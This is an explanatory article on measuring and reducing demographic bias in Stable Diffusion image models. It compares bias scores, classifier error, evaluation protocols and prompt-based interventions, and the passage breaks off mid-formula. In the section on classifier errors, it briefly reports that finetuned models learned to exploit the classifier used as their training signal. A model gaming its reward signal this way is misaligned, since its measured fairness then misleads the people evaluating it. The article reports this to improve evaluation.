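# Prompting versus finetuning to reduce demographic bias in Stable Diffusion models

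## How Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into a skewed set of images

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, which generate pictures from a written description called a prompt. Stability AI released the first public version in August 2022 with the company Runway and the CompVis research group at LMU Munich, and put the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) online for anyone to download. Much of the research on demographic bias in image generation uses these models because researchers can inspect and modify them.

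"A photo of a doctor" is a neutral prompt because it names an occupation but no gender, race or age. The model still has to depict someone, and over a few hundred images some groups appear far more often than others. Attributes here are properties that a viewer or a classifier judges from the image, namely perceived gender, race, skin tone and age. People who want a different mix can change the prompt, or they can finetune the model, which means training it further to change its weights. How much either approach can achieve depends partly on where the skew arises between prompt and image.

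### From prompt to picture

A network called the text encoder first turns the prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images so that a caption and its picture have similar vectors. The vector for "doctor" is therefore close to the vectors of typical pictures captioned with that word.

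The picture begins as random noise determined by a number called the seed. A denoising network then removes the noise over a few dozen steps. To train the network, developers mix a real image with noise, multiplying the image by √ᾱ and the noise by √(1 − ᾱ), where ᾱ runs from near 1 (a nearly clean image) to near 0 (nearly pure noise). The network learns to predict the noise that was added. At each step of generation, it predicts the noise in the unfinished picture, and the program subtracts part of that noise. Cross-attention layers connect each region of the picture to the prompt's vectors at every step, so the text influences the whole process.

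Stable Diffusion does its denoising in a compressed space. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained the denoising network on compact encodings of images instead of pixels, which sharply reduced the computation needed. They also added the cross-attention layers that let text guide the network. An image decoder then expands the finished encoding into a full picture.

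One more mechanism, classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt's vectors and once with those of an empty prompt. The program then combines the two:

guided prediction = empty prediction + scale × (prompt prediction − empty prediction)

At a guidance scale of 1, the program uses the model's prediction for the prompt unchanged. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 default to 7.5, which multiplies the difference between the prediction for "a photo of a doctor" and the prediction for an empty prompt. The resulting images fit the prompt better but vary less. If that difference includes a shift toward male figures, guidance amplifies the shift along with features such as the white coat.

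Gender becomes visible partway through denoising. *LightFair* (2025), which proposes a way to debias the text encoder, includes frames from the denoising of a "male doctor" and a "female doctor". The two are almost impossible to tell apart about 30% of the way through, and hair and facial features appear later. Changing the text guidance near the end has little effect on the proportions of men and women, because these features have already formed.

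### The versions, and which are current

| Version | Text encoders | Denoising network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.5 (2022) | CLIP, 123 million parameters | U-Net, 860 million parameters |
| 2.1 (2022) | A larger CLIP-type encoder, 340 million | U-Net, 866 million |
| SDXL (2023) | Two CLIP-type encoders | A larger U-Net |
| 3 (2024) | Two CLIP-type encoders and T5, a language model | Transformer, 2 billion in the Medium model |
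| 3.5 (2024) | The same three | Transformer, 2.5 billion in Medium, 8.1 billion in Large |

The biggest change in architecture came with version 3, which replaced the U-Net with a transformer. A U-Net processes the image at several resolutions and takes in the text through its cross-attention layers. The transformer mixes text and image vectors inside the same blocks, so a method written for a U-Net's cross-attention layers needs reworking before it can run on version 3 or 3.5.

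Stable Diffusion 3.5 is two years old and still the newest version. In late November 2026, Stability AI's *Select a license* page offered the Stable Diffusion 3.5 suite and SDXL Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL, as its image models. Debiasing research has relied on older versions. Most of the methods that *LightFair* compares itself with were originally tested on version 1.5, and two of them on 2.1.

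In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, its October 2024 release announcement, Stability AI promised images "representative of the world, not just one type of person", without extensive prompting. It also described the greater variation between seeds as deliberate. The announcement gives no demographic counts to support the promise, so it doesn't show on its own whether newer models still need debiasing.

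### Where the skew comes from

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 were trained on the English part of LAION-5B, about 2.3 billion captioned images that the German non-profit LAION gathered from the web. Those images are already skewed. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, searched the captions for the word "engineer" and found that 25% of the people in the matching pictures looked female. Nobody outside Stability AI can repeat that search for its newest model, whose model card, *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, describes the training data only as a wide variety that includes synthetic data and filtered public data.

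The text encoder's output is also skewed, before any denoising. CLIP represents both text and images as vectors, so the distance between a prompt and a set of images can be measured. For each of 80 occupations, *LightFair* measured the distance from the neutral prompt's vector to the average vector of male images and to the average vector of female images for that occupation. It then counted genders in 500 images per occupation generated from the neutral prompt. Occupations with a larger absolute difference between the two distances produced more skewed images. In the two cases plotted separately, "CEO" was closer to the male images and "nurse" was closer to the female ones.

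The paper describes this as "a clear trend", but it is a correlation. CLIP and the denoising network both learned from captioned web images, so a stereotype common to both sets of data would produce the same pattern even if the encoder contributed little. The same researchers found better evidence when they retrained the text encoder alone and the images became more balanced. This shows that retraining the encoder can correct the skew, but not how much of the skew started in the encoder.

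*LightFair* then argues that the denoising network enlarges the gap. For six occupations, the researchers measured how much closer the neutral prompt's vector was to the vector of either the male or the female prompt than to the other. They measured the same difference among the generated images, using the average vectors of neutral, male and female pictures. The gap was larger in the images, which they interpreted as amplification.

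This test is weaker than the one over 80 occupations, partly because six is a small sample. It also compares a distance between texts with a distance between images, and CLIP may not place men and women equally far apart in both. When most "doctor" images show men, their average vector will be close to the male average, so the image gap is partly another measure of the skew in the output. The researchers also kept the guidance scale at 7.5 throughout, so a larger gap could come from the overshoot in the guidance formula as well as from anything the network learned.

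*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), similarly argues that bias enters at the text encoder and that the denoising network exaggerates it by defaulting to the most probable kind of person. The survey adds the compression stage as a third source, since an autoencoder that handles common features best may discard details of particular skin tones or facial structures. It holds that these sources are structurally the same in U-Net and transformer models. The compression argument is plausible, but the survey bases it on reasoning about the architecture and reports no measurement of how much detail is lost.

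### Does the model exaggerate its training data?

Smith and colleagues illustrate amplification with engineers, who are 25% female in the training images but about 10% female in the generated ones. The figures come from Seshadri and colleagues, who used them to argue nearly the opposite.

Their study covered 62 occupations in versions 1.4 and 1.5. For each occupation they wrote four neutral prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt. They kept images with a single detectable face, had CLIP classify the person as male or female, and dropped cases where its confidence was below 90%. They treated a sample of training images in the same way. If G is the percentage of women among the generated images and T the percentage among the training images, then

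amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For engineers, that gives 40 − 25, or 15 points further from an even split. Averaged over all occupations and prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to add 12.57 points.

Comparing the generated images with all the training images for an occupation is misleading, because almost 60% of the training captions stated a gender, while the test prompts never did. Caption writers also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics contained a gender word, against 30% for male mechanics. A search for every caption containing "mechanic" therefore includes many women whose captions state their gender, whereas a prompt with no gender word is more like the captions that don't state one. Among engineers whose captions gave no gender, 10% were female, the same share as in the model's images.

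Occupation words can also mean different things in the training captions and in the generated images. "President" in a LAION caption might refer to the head of a business association or a cricket board, but when the prompt gave no further detail, the model mostly drew heads of state, often American ones.

Seshadri and colleagues removed these mismatches step by step. Leaving out captions that stated a gender reduced amplification from 12.57 points to 8.66. Choosing the 500 captions most similar in wording to each prompt, with gendered captions left in, reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions without a gender word.

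Amplification was still statistically different from zero in the final experiment, and the result depended heavily on the prompt's phrasing. With both corrections in place, "A photo of the face of" an occupation left 1.11 points unexplained, while "A portrait photo of" left 8.72. Attorneys were mostly male in portraits but mostly female "at work". The study covers only binary gender and leaves out occupations whose skew changed direction between training and generation. It also cannot isolate the text encoder's contribution to the amplification, because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data.

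Still, most of the apparent amplification looks like a caption effect. That is compatible with *LightFair*'s claim about denoising, because *LightFair* compares two stages inside the model, while the caption study compares the output with the training data. A denoising network could widen a gap it receives from the text encoder and thereby reproduce fairly accurately what unlabelled engineers looked like in LAION.

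For someone who wants balanced images, the dispute changes little about the problem, since the engineers are 10% female either way, but it does affect the choice of remedy. When a training caption stated a gender and the researchers used it as a prompt, the generated person matched the gender in the training picture 98.41% of the time. The model can draw female engineers, but it has mostly learned to draw a man when the prompt doesn't state the engineer's gender. That is a reason to expect that adding a single word to the prompt will change the images substantially.

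### Where an intervention can act

A person can intervene at five points in the pipeline before or during denoising. These points differ in what the person has to keep and how much of the model they have to control.

| Point of intervention | What is stored | What changes at generation | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | A list of group words or a written instruction | The text that enters the text encoder | Not needed |
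| Soft prompts | A few trained vectors | Extra vectors join the prompt's word vectors | Needed for training and use; no weight changes |
| Prompt vectors | A projection matrix or a small added network | The text encoder's output, before it reaches the denoising network | Needed in practice to intercept the vectors; no weight changes |
| Text-encoder weights | New weights or a LoRA file | The same words yield different vectors | Needed; weights change |
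| Denoising-network weights | New weights, edited matrices or a LoRA file | The same vectors yield different images | Needed; weights change |

Smith and colleagues also list guidance during denoising, in which an additional signal, often from a separate network, corrects the image at each step. This approach changes neither the prompt nor the weights, so it falls somewhat outside a comparison of prompting and finetuning.

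The LoRA file in the last two rows comes from low-rank adaptation, a way of finetuning a network without changing its original weights. Most of those weights are in large matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, so that the network uses W + BA. The rank is the shared inner dimension of B and A, and it determines how many numbers they hold. A 768 by 768 matrix, a typical size in CLIP's text encoder, holds 589,824 numbers. At rank 50, the setting that *LightFair* uses, B and A together hold 76,800, about 13% as many. A developer can keep B and A in a separate file and switch them off, or add their product permanently to W. LoRA counts as finetuning either way, because it changes the calculation inside the network.

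Soft prompts are harder to classify as either prompting or finetuning. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that is placed among the prompt's word vectors and corresponds to no real word. A developer finds these vectors by training with example images or some other objective, which takes a good deal of computation, much as finetuning does. But the model's weights don't change, and deleting the vectors restores the original behaviour exactly, so soft prompts belong with prompting in what they alter.

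Published comparisons do not always separate prompting from finetuning in the same way. *LightFair* groups ITI-GEN, a soft-prompt method, and EntiGen with methods that finetune the text encoder, even though EntiGen only appends a written sentence to the prompt.

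## Setting a target and measuring the bias

Before changing the prompt or the weights, a developer has to decide what mix of people the images should show and how to measure whether the model produces it. Debiasing papers make these decisions differently, so the same bias score in two papers can reflect different amounts of skew.

### Choosing a target

Smith and colleagues sort the targets in the literature into three families. Demographic parity requires equal shares, such as half women and half men for every occupation. Proportional representation means matching the shares in a real population, often the US workforce as counted by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Performance parity requires equal quality, so that a picture of a female doctor is as realistic and as faithful to its prompt as one of a male doctor. Because performance parity doesn't set shares, a model could satisfy it while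 generating almost no female engineers, as long as those few images were as good as its images of male engineers.

Many debiasing papers aim for equal shares, and the survey criticizes them for seldom justifying that choice. Equal shares ignore base rates, and a developer can reach 50/50 while still serving one group badly. A target based on workforce demographics depends on the country and year chosen, and it reproduces any exclusion that shaped that workforce. The survey also cites user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is, but these studies don't settle which target is better. Proportional images would leave viewers with more accurate beliefs, while equal shares might do more to weaken a stereotype.

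In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) let whoever trains the model choose any target distribution. They tested a target of 75% young and 25% old people, with equal shares for gender and race.

Smith and colleagues use "target fairness" for studies that name an ideal and measure the distance to it, and "threshold fairness" for studies that also fix an acceptable deviation. One study they cite, by Naik and Nushi, checked whether each occupation came within a 5% band around US workforce figures, and only 8 of 43 did. The distinction is hard to apply consistently, and the survey lists this study under target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another. But the complaint behind it is sound, because without a stated threshold, researchers can present any reduction in the gap as fairness achieved.

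### The bias score

Shen and colleagues score one prompt at a time. They generate a batch of images, have a classifier assign each image to one of K groups according to its largest face, and average the gaps between the groups:

bias score = sum of |freq(i) − freq(j)| over all pairs of groups ÷ (K(K − 1)/2)

Here freq(i) is the share of images that show group i, and K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. *LightFair* uses the same formula under the name Bias-O. If 42 of 60 doctors look male and 18 look female, the gender score is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If four racial groups have shares of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the gaps between the six pairs add up to 2.00, so the score is 2.00 / 6 = 0.33.

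Bias is highest when a prompt yields only one group. That group's share of the images then differs by 1 from that of each of the other K − 1 groups, and every other pair differs by 0. Averaging over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs gives a maximum bias of 2/K, which is 1 for two groups, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for eight.

Published scores are easier to compare as percentages of these maximums. For the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, Shen and colleagues report an average score of 0.67 for gender and 0.42 for race. The race score is lower but closer to its maximum, at 84% compared with 67% for gender. If a single prompt has a race score of 0.42, between 76% and 88% of the people in its images belong to one group, depending on how the rest are divided. *LightFair* counts three racial groups, which raises the maximum to 0.67. Its score of 0.54 for the same model is 81% of that maximum, so the two papers found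 about the same degree of racial skew.

A perfectly balanced model wouldn't score 0 either, for the same reason that 60 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 30 heads. Suppose each of n images independently shows one of K groups with equal probability. The difference between two groups' shares then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2/(Kn). For an approximately normal variable, the average absolute value is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, so

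expected score ≈ √(2/π) × √(2/(Kn)) = 2/√(πKn)

Shen and colleagues used 60 images per prompt for gender, 80 for race and 160 for the eight combinations of the two, so even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 for gender, 0.06 for race and 0.03 for the combinations by chance. Averaging over their 50 test occupations makes these values steadier but doesn't lower them, because absolute differences cannot cancel out. Chance matters most when the true gap is small, as it is after a successful intervention. One version of their finetuning reached a race score of 0.09, only about 0.03 above the score for perfect balance.

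The calculation assumes independent draws. Alternating "female" and "male" in successive prompts fixes the split in advance, so the score can fall below this chance level if the images match the prompts.

### Other scores from the same counts

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, report a score that rises with fairness. With p(i) as the share of group i,

fairness = 1 − sum of |p(i) − 1/K| ÷ (2(1 − 1/K))

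The fairness score runs from 0 for a single group to 1 for equal shares, for any number of groups. With two groups, the sum equals the gap between their shares and the divisor is 1, so the fairness score is 1 minus the bias score for the same frequencies. With more groups, there is no fixed conversion between the two scores. For example, shares of 88%, 4%, 4% and 4% and shares of 76%, 24%, 0% and 0% both have a bias score of 0.42, but their fairness scores are 0.16 and 0.32.

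Fu and colleagues generated only 12 images per prompt, so even a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.77 on gender. The table shows this value converted to the bias score, alongside the values for the other two papers.

| Measurement | Groups | Images per prompt | Worst possible bias score | Score of a balanced model by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, gender | 2 | 60 | 1 | 0.10 |
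| Shen and colleagues, race | 4 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Shen and colleagues, gender and race combined | 8 | 160 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| *LightFair*, gender | 2 | 100 | 1 | 0.08 |
| *LightFair*, race | 3 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Fu and colleagues, gender | 2 | 12 | 1 | 0.23 |

*Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues at Runway, 2023) used the disparate impact ratio, which is the share of women divided by the share of men, or the share of darker-skinned people divided by that of lighter-skinned people. It treated a model as biased if the ratio fell below 0.8. If r is the smaller of two shares divided by the larger, the bias score is (1 − r)/(1 + r), so a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a bias score of 0.11, or a split of about 44 to 56.

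The 0.8 rule gives a pass mark, which other papers lack, but it needs a large sample. With 60 images per prompt, a perfectly balanced model would fall outside the 44% to 56% range by chance on more than a third of prompts. About 310 images per prompt would reduce that to 5%. Runway also applied the rule in only one direction, always putting men and lighter-skinned people in the denominator. One finetuned model drew 61% women and passed with a ratio of 1.57, but a model that drew 61% men would have failed.

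*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) uses another variant, the deviation ratio. It measures how far the group furthest from its equal share is from that share, then divides this gap by the largest possible gap. For two groups, the deviation ratio equals the bias score.

All these measures assume that equal shares are the goal, so a model that exactly met a target of 75% young and 25% old people would have a bias score of 0.50. For unequal targets, a better measure is half the sum of |share − target share| over the groups. This equals the fraction of images that would have to show someone from a different group to meet the target, so it is 0 when the model meets the target.

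### Why each prompt needs its own shares

Suppose a model draws 100 nurses, all women, and 100 engineers, all men. Pooling the images gives a female share of one half and a bias score of 0, although each prompt scores 1. Measuring the bias therefore requires calculating the gender shares and bias score for each prompt, then averaging the scores across prompts.

Age in the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes close to this extreme case. Shen and colleagues found that 20.2% of the people across their test occupations looked old, near their 25% target. But the share varied by about 26 percentage points from one occupation to another, and every senator looked old.

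Esposito and colleagues ran 340 prompts with ten seeds each but published only the shares across all prompts. Their figures can show that a model draws more women than before, but not whether it stopped drawing women as nurses and men as engineers. Splitting the data by prompt wouldn't help much, because with only ten images per prompt, even a balanced model would get a bias score of about 0.25 by chance.

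Separate scores for gender and race can hide a skew in the same way. If a prompt's images show white women, Asian women, Black men and Indian men in equal numbers, gender and race are each balanced, but four of the eight combinations never appear, and the combined score is 0.14 out of a possible 0.25. When Shen and colleagues added age, they matched the age target within each combination of gender and race, so that the model couldn't meet it by drawing young white women and old Black men.

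### What classifier errors do to the score

People rarely label thousands of images by hand, so nearly all these frequencies come from a classifier. Because the attributes are perceived, human labels are the only standard for checking its predictions.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, worked out how mistakes change the measured shares. Let a be the probability that the classifier recognises a woman as a woman, and b the probability that it recognises a man as a man. The measured female share then combines the women it gets right with the men it gets wrong:

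measured share = true share × a + (1 − true share) × (1 − b)

Solving for the true share gives a correction:

true share = (measured share − (1 − b)) ÷ (a + b − 1)

To test the correction, people labelled about 9,000 faces from each of two older face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. For one of the older generators, 64% of the faces were female. A classifier that recognised about 80% of women and 92% of men estimated the share at 53%, which would give a bias score of 0.06 instead of 0.28. The correction raised the estimate to 64%.

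Teo and colleagues used CLIP to label the Stable Diffusion images, and it was right 98.7% of the time on average. For one prompt, people labeled 18.6% of the images as showing women, and CLIP labeled 20.3%. Teo and colleagues report this as a 9% error relative to the true share. It changes the bias score from 0.63 to 0.59, which is too little to alter any conclusion about how skewed the original model is but could reverse the ranking of two debiasing methods whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

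A gender classifier that makes errors at the same rate for both genders makes a skewed model look fairer than it is. If the classifier is right with probability a for each gender, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 2a − 1. At 90% accuracy, a true gap of 0.67 is measured as 0.54.

Skin tone is much harder to classify than gender. Esposito and colleagues used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, and compared its answers with their own labels on 750 images. The two matched 99.9% of the time on gender but only 63.4% of the time on skin tone, where the options were "light", "medium" and "black". If BLIP-2's mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong tones, the measured gap between any two tones would be about 45% of the true gap. The real mistakes may well be less even. Unlike the other two options, "black" also names a race, and BLIP-2 labelled only 2% of the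 original model's images "medium".

Images that the classifier cannot label are another source of error. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of social bias in image generators, reruns its labelling model when it returns "unknown" and discards the image if the model keeps failing. Discarding 10 of 50 images of women and none of 50 images of men would turn an even split into a bias score of 0.11.

Finetuning adds a problem that no fixed correction can solve, because the model may learn to exploit the classifier. When Shen and colleagues finetuned the U-Net with a classifier's output as the training signal, some images showed a person whom the classifier assigned to one gender and a human viewer would assign to the other. They therefore evaluated their models with separately trained classifiers, but these may share weaknesses with the classifiers used for finetuning. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image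 Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025), which reuses their evaluation pipeline, describes its classifiers as trained on CelebA and FairFace, the same two collections of labelled face photographs used to train the finetuning classifiers.

### The categories behind the numbers

Most of these papers count only two genders. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, explaining that public datasets for non-binary people are lacking and that it is unclear what would visually represent them. With only two categories, the classifier must assign androgynous faces to one group or the other, so a model that draws men and women equally often can get the same score as one that draws ambiguous faces which the classifier splits evenly.

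Race categories vary from paper to paper. Shen and colleagues merged the FairFace categories into four because classifiers confused some of them: Black, Indian, Asian, and a group combining white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. *LightFair* uses white, Black and Asian. Fu and colleagues use Asian, Black, Latino Hispanic, Middle Eastern and white. A target of equal shares would therefore make a third of the people white in *LightFair* and a fifth in Fu and colleagues' paper. Under Shen and colleagues' categories, a model could reach a perfect score without generating any Latino or Middle Eastern people.

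Race is also a poor substitute for skin tone. Esposito and colleagues used ethnicity words in the prompts for their training images to get a range of skin tones, but they stress that an ethnicity doesn't imply a particular tone. They use three skin tones, while the Fitzpatrick scale has six and the Monk scale has ten.

### Measuring quality and diversity

A model can get a low bias score even if its faces are badly drawn or its doctors no longer look like doctors, so researchers also report several other measures.

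| Measure | What it compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-T | An image and its prompt, as CLIP vectors | Deformed faces and other flaws that don't affect the match |
| CLIP-I | An image and the original model's image for the same prompt and seed, as CLIP vectors | Whether the change was desirable |
| DINO | The same two images, as vectors from a network trained without captions | Whether the change was desirable |
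| FID | Statistics of the generated images and of a set of real photographs | The prompt, and the quality of any single image |
| MUSIQ | Nothing: a network trained on human ratings scores each image alone | The prompt, and repetition across images |
| Bias-Q | The average CLIP-T of different groups for one neutral prompt | Groups that never appear |
| Vendi score | Every image in a set with every other | Image quality and fit to the prompt |

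The CLIP and DINO measures use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Papers scale CLIP-T differently. For the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, Shen and colleagues report 0.39, while *LightFair* reports 29.31. Fu and colleagues multiply the similarity by 2.5. The papers also use different versions of CLIP, so the figures are comparable only within a paper.

CLIP-T also inherits CLIP's associations, such as the one between "CEO" and pictures of men, so a good picture of a female CEO may score lower than an equally good one of a male CEO. The choice of CLIP model for scoring also matters. Shen and colleagues trained with one version of CLIP and tested with another. *LightFair* measures CLIP-T with the same CLIP model whose text encoder it finetunes for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which may inflate its scores.

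CLIP-I and DINO measure how similar an image is to the original model's output, so the original biased model would score a perfect 1 on both. Both scores fall when an intervention turns a male doctor into a female one, as intended. They are more informative for images that already showed the desired group, or for prompts that mention no people, because any large change in those images is unintended.

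FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, summarises two sets of images by the mean and covariance of features from a recognition network and measures how far apart the summaries are, so lower is better. The score depends heavily on the reference set. *LightFair* uses FairFace, which was designed to be balanced by race, gender and age. A debiased model may come closer to FairFace simply because its faces are more varied, so a lower FID there doesn't purely reflect better picture quality. FID also tends to be too high when the sample is small.

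Bias-Q, from *LightFair*, measures performance parity. It uses the bias score's formula but replaces each group's frequency with the average CLIP-T score of that group's images. If every nurse in the sample is female, there are no male nurses to score, so the groups can't be compared. When a group has only two or three images, its average is mostly noise.

None of the measures described so far would reliably reveal a model that draws the same woman every time it draws a female doctor. The Vendi score can. It starts from a table of similarities between all n images, with 1s on the diagonal, divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. Then

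Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ log λ)

The result is an effective number of distinct images. It is 1 if all n images are identical and n if no two have anything in common. A hundred copies of one man would score 1, but fifty copies of him and fifty of one entirely dissimilar woman would score 2. The score should be computed within each group, so that each set of copies scores 1. It depends on the features that define similarity, and varied backgrounds can raise it even when the faces are alike. It also tends to grow with the number of images, so a fair comparison needs equal numbers from each group and each model.

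When pictures show several people, a model's totals can balance even if no single picture is mixed, for example if half of its group portraits contain only women and the other half only men. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön calculate an entropy for each image, scaled so that 0 means everyone belongs to one combination of gender and race and 1 means the group is as mixed as its size allows. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a method that pushes the whole prompt toward one group at a time reduced the deviation ratio for race from 0.62 to 0.07. But the average entropy also fell, from 0.55 to 0.32, which means the people within each picture were, on average, less mixed in gender and race.

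### A measurement protocol

These problems suggest an order of work for anyone comparing interventions.

1. Write down the target, the categories and the pass mark before generating images. A usable pass mark names both a tolerance and a number of prompts, for example "within 10 points of the target for at least 45 of 50 occupations".

2. Use several phrasings of each neutral prompt. Teo and colleagues found that "A photo with the face of an individual" gave 18.6% women in Stable Diffusion, while "a person" in place of "an individual" gave 54.8%. A method tested on one template may only have corrected that template.

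3. Test on occupations that played no part in building the intervention. Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others, then added 40 prompts taken from web captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting."

4. Generate enough images for the chosen tolerance. Near an even split, the 95% margin of error on one group's share is about 13 points with 60 images, 10 points with 100 and 5 points with 400. A 5-point tolerance therefore calls for at least 400 images per prompt. Run the original and modified models on the same prompts and seeds.

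5. Keep the classifier used for testing separate from any used in training, preferably with different training data as well as different weights. Count the images it cannot label, and check whether the intervention changes that number.

6. Have people label a few hundred images from the original model and a few hundred from each modified one. A single set of error rates isn't enough, because finetuning can change how often the classifier is wrong. In *ContextBias* (2026), three annotators answered 23 questions about sets drawn from 1,200 generated images. They agreed with one another 91% of the time, while the automated pipeline agreed with their consensus 83% of the time. Their questions went beyond gender and race, so these rates are only a rough guide to what a demographic check would find.

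7. Publish the shares for every prompt, with the average bias score, its maximum and its chance level. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts as well as images, since occupations differ far more than repeated batches of the same one. Report prompt fidelity, image quality and within-group diversity for each group separately.

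## Changing the words of the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest intervention to try because any user can do it. Researchers use "prompting" to refer to two different procedures. A fairness instruction is a general request, such as "irrespective of gender", that names no group and stays the same in every prompt, so the image model has to produce the mix of people itself. Attribute sampling adds a group word such as "female" or "male" to each prompt. A program randomly selects or rotates these words according to the target distribution, so the image model only has to depict the kind of person each prompt names.

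### Instructions that name no group

Stable Diffusion generates each image independently, even when it runs several as a batch. Four images of a doctor use the same prompt vectors but start from different noise. A request for a diverse set therefore only adds a few words to the description of each individual image.

The extra words can still change the images because they change the prompt's vectors. Let p be the probability that an image for a given prompt shows a woman. An instruction might raise p for engineers from 0.10 to 0.30. To balance the images, the same words would have to make p 0.50 for every occupation, raising it for engineers and lowering it for nurses. Even then, if each image were generated independently, only 37.5% of batches of four would show two women and two men, and one batch in eight would show a single gender.

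Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* Their benchmark, ENTIGEN, contains 246 prompts about professions, objects and weddings. They appended sentences such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender" and, as a control, ethical statements unrelated to gender, such as "if honesty is the best policy". To calculate their score, they added up the gaps between the numbers of men and women across the professions and divided by the number of people counted, which is close to an average bias score.

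When CLIP labelled the images, Stable Diffusion's gender score for professions fell from 0.84 to 0.71 with "irrespective of their gender" and to 0.66 with "if all genders can be" followed by the profession. The irrelevant statements raised it to 0.93 and 0.91. When people labelled the images, the two gender instructions lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.68 and 0.71, but the sentence about honesty lowered it further, to 0.53.

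The human labels covered only police officers and doctors, so a few images could account for the honesty result. The result still shows why a test of an instruction needs an irrelevant sentence for comparison. Stable Diffusion also often drew several people in response to the instructions, and the score leaves out pictures that annotators could not assign to one gender. Bansal and colleagues say they do not recommend such instructions as a practical remedy.

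Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested a more direct instruction on five models. They added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch" to prompts for five occupations, along with requests for a single person, no stereotypes and a realistic style. Their sample code requests only one image per call, even though the instruction refers to a batch. They generated ten images per occupation with and without the instruction, and people labelled the results. The table shows the share of women for SDXL Turbo and for FLUX.1-dev, a downloadable model from Black Forest Labs. The last row gives bias scores derived from those shares.

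| Occupation | SDXL Turbo, neutral prompt | SDXL Turbo, with instruction | FLUX.1-dev, neutral prompt | FLUX.1-dev, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0% | 60% | 56% | 33% |
| Nurse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Software engineer | 0% | 30% | 0% | 43% |
| Teacher | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Athlete | 0% | 100% | 40% | 22% |
| Average gender bias score | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

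The instruction reduced bias in SDXL Turbo's images of CEOs and software engineers, had no effect on its images of nurses and teachers, and changed its athletes from all men to all women. This overcorrection left the athletes' bias score at 1, the same as before. xAI's Grok-2 Image overcorrected in the same way for both CEOs and software engineers.

Race shows a similar problem. With Asian, Black and white as the categories, SDXL Turbo's average race score rose from 0.57 to 0.60, out of a possible 0.67. White people no longer appeared in the four occupations where the neutral prompt had shown them, but every nurse was now Black and every teacher Asian. FLUX.1-dev improved on race, from 0.48 to 0.31. With ten images, even a balanced model would score about 0.25 on gender and 0.21 on race by chance. The small changes therefore mean little, though chance doesn't explain a result of ten women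 out of ten.

An instruction might work better if it fitted the occupation. Park, An and colleagues tried this in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* with SANA and Qwen-Image, two image models whose text encoder is a language model or vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). These encoders receive a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before every user's prompt. The method, FairPro, has the encoder's language model list the stereotypes that a user's prompt might trigger and then write a new system prompt for it. For "An accountant", the new system prompt asked for a description that represented various genders, ages, ethnic backgrounds, body types and abilities.

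Park and colleagues generated ten images for each of 1,024 prompts and scored how far the images were from equal shares of each group, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, FairPro lowered the score from 0.876 to 0.790 for SANA and from 0.902 to 0.844 for Qwen-Image. On the 256 prompts that gave only an occupation, a fixed fairness instruction did slightly worse than the default system prompt, at 0.872 against 0.857 for SANA and 0.880 against 0.859 for Qwen-Image. Tailoring the instruction helped, but most of the skew remained. One likely reason is that a request for "various genders" doesn't specify which gender the next image should show.

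FairPro can't be applied directly to Stable Diffusion, whose text encoders take no system prompt. But the same study shows that the newest Stable Diffusion models still need an intervention. Versions 3.5 Medium and 3.5 Large had the lowest overall bias of the six models tested, yet their gender scores were 0.78 and 0.76. For two groups, this measure equals the bias score.

### Naming the group for each image

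Attribute sampling requires less of the model because each prompt specifies a gender, as in "a photo of a female engineer." The program balances the mix by using "female" and "male" equally often, so any remaining gender skew comes from images that don't match the word in their prompt.

Let f be the probability that a prompt with "female" yields a woman, and m the probability that a prompt with "male" yields a man. If half the prompts contain each word, then

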